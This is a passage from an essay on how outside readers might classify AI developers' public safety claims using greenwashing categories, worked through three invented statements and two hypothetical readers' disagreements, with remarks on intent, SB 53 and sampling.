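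A developer might publish a model's refusal rate without reporting any results for long conversations. Perhaps nobody thought to test them, or a manager wrongly decided they were no riskier than short ones, or the company ran the test and left out the result because it disliked it. The published sentence would be the same in all three cases, so outsiders asked to place it on the scale would be guessing.

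Accountancy Europe borrows from the study of fraud the idea that people tend to commit fraud when they feel pressure, have an opportunity and can justify the act to themselves. This helps a little, because outsiders can often see the first two conditions. AI developers compete fiercely, and few outsiders can check their internal tests. But careful developers face the same conditions, and Accountancy Europe says that pressure and opportunity can also produce honest mistakes. Only self-justification distinguishes the fraudulent company, and evidence of that is usually in private messages.

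There is good reason to keep intent out of the categories and record it separately when there is evidence of it. An Attorney General can demand a company's emails, so it makes sense for California's law to include a good-faith test. People classifying public statements can't, and asking them to judge intent would make them agree less often without making their answers more accurate.

### Three statements and two readers

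The statements and readers in the following example are invented, though each reader has a reasonable argument. The example doesn't show how often people would disagree about real statements, because the invented ones all fall near a border between categories.

1. "Our new model refuses 98% of harmful requests." The page does not describe the test.
2. "Outside experts test every frontier model before we release it." A link leads to a report, which says that the experts had five days with the latest model.
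3. "Powerful AI is coming whoever builds it, so careful companies should be at the frontier."

| Statement | Scheme | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Seven sins | No proof | Vagueness |
| | 1993 grid | Product, omission | Product, vague |
| **2** | Seven sins | None | False labels |
| | 1993 grid | Process, acceptable | Image, omission |
| **3** | Seven sins | Lesser of two evils | None |
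| | 1993 grid | Combination, omission | Fact, acceptable |

The disagreement about the first statement is minor. Reader A noticed the missing test, Reader B noticed that "harmful" is undefined, and each would probably accept the other's point. If they could choose more than one sin, as TerraChoice's analysts could from 2009, they would choose the same two. On the grid, they would both choose "combination". The developer could address both points by publishing the test questions or a description of them.

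For the second statement, the readers first need a rule about whether the linked page counts as part of the claim. Reader A followed the link and is satisfied because the company disclosed the five days. Reader B judged the sentence alone and thinks it sounds like outside approval. TerraChoice accepts evidence on a website, which favours A, while the EU looks for the explanation in the same place as the claim, which favours B. Even with a rule, the readers might disagree about whether ordinary people take "test" to mean "approve". A survey could answer that, as the Federal Trade Commission's did for "eco-friendly".

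A and B also disagree about the subject of the claim. A sees outside testing as a step in making the model, while B sees the company as using the reputation of independent experts. A written instruction could settle this, for example by counting any claim about a procedure as a process claim, whoever carries out the procedure.

The third statement is the hardest to classify. Reader A thinks it distracts people from the danger of building such systems at all and leaves out how much the careful company speeds up its rivals. Reader B thinks it is an argument that anyone is free to reject, not a claim about a product. The grid doesn't list misleading comparison as a fault, so A has to classify the statement under omission. More detailed instructions would not resolve the disagreement, because the two readers disagree about what would happen if the careful company stopped.

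SB 53 would also treat the three claims differently. It would cover the first only if the "harmful requests" include catastrophic ones. The second is more clearly about managing catastrophic risk, and a court might ask whether five days was so short that the sentence misled people. The third is mostly a forecast, so it would be hard to prove materially false.

A real test of these schemes would need a large random sample of developers' statements, including faultless ones, plus extra examples of the rarer faults. A random sample of 200 statements might contain only two or three false labels. As with Argentina's television advertisements, readers could then agree almost perfectly overall without showing whether they can recognise a false label.
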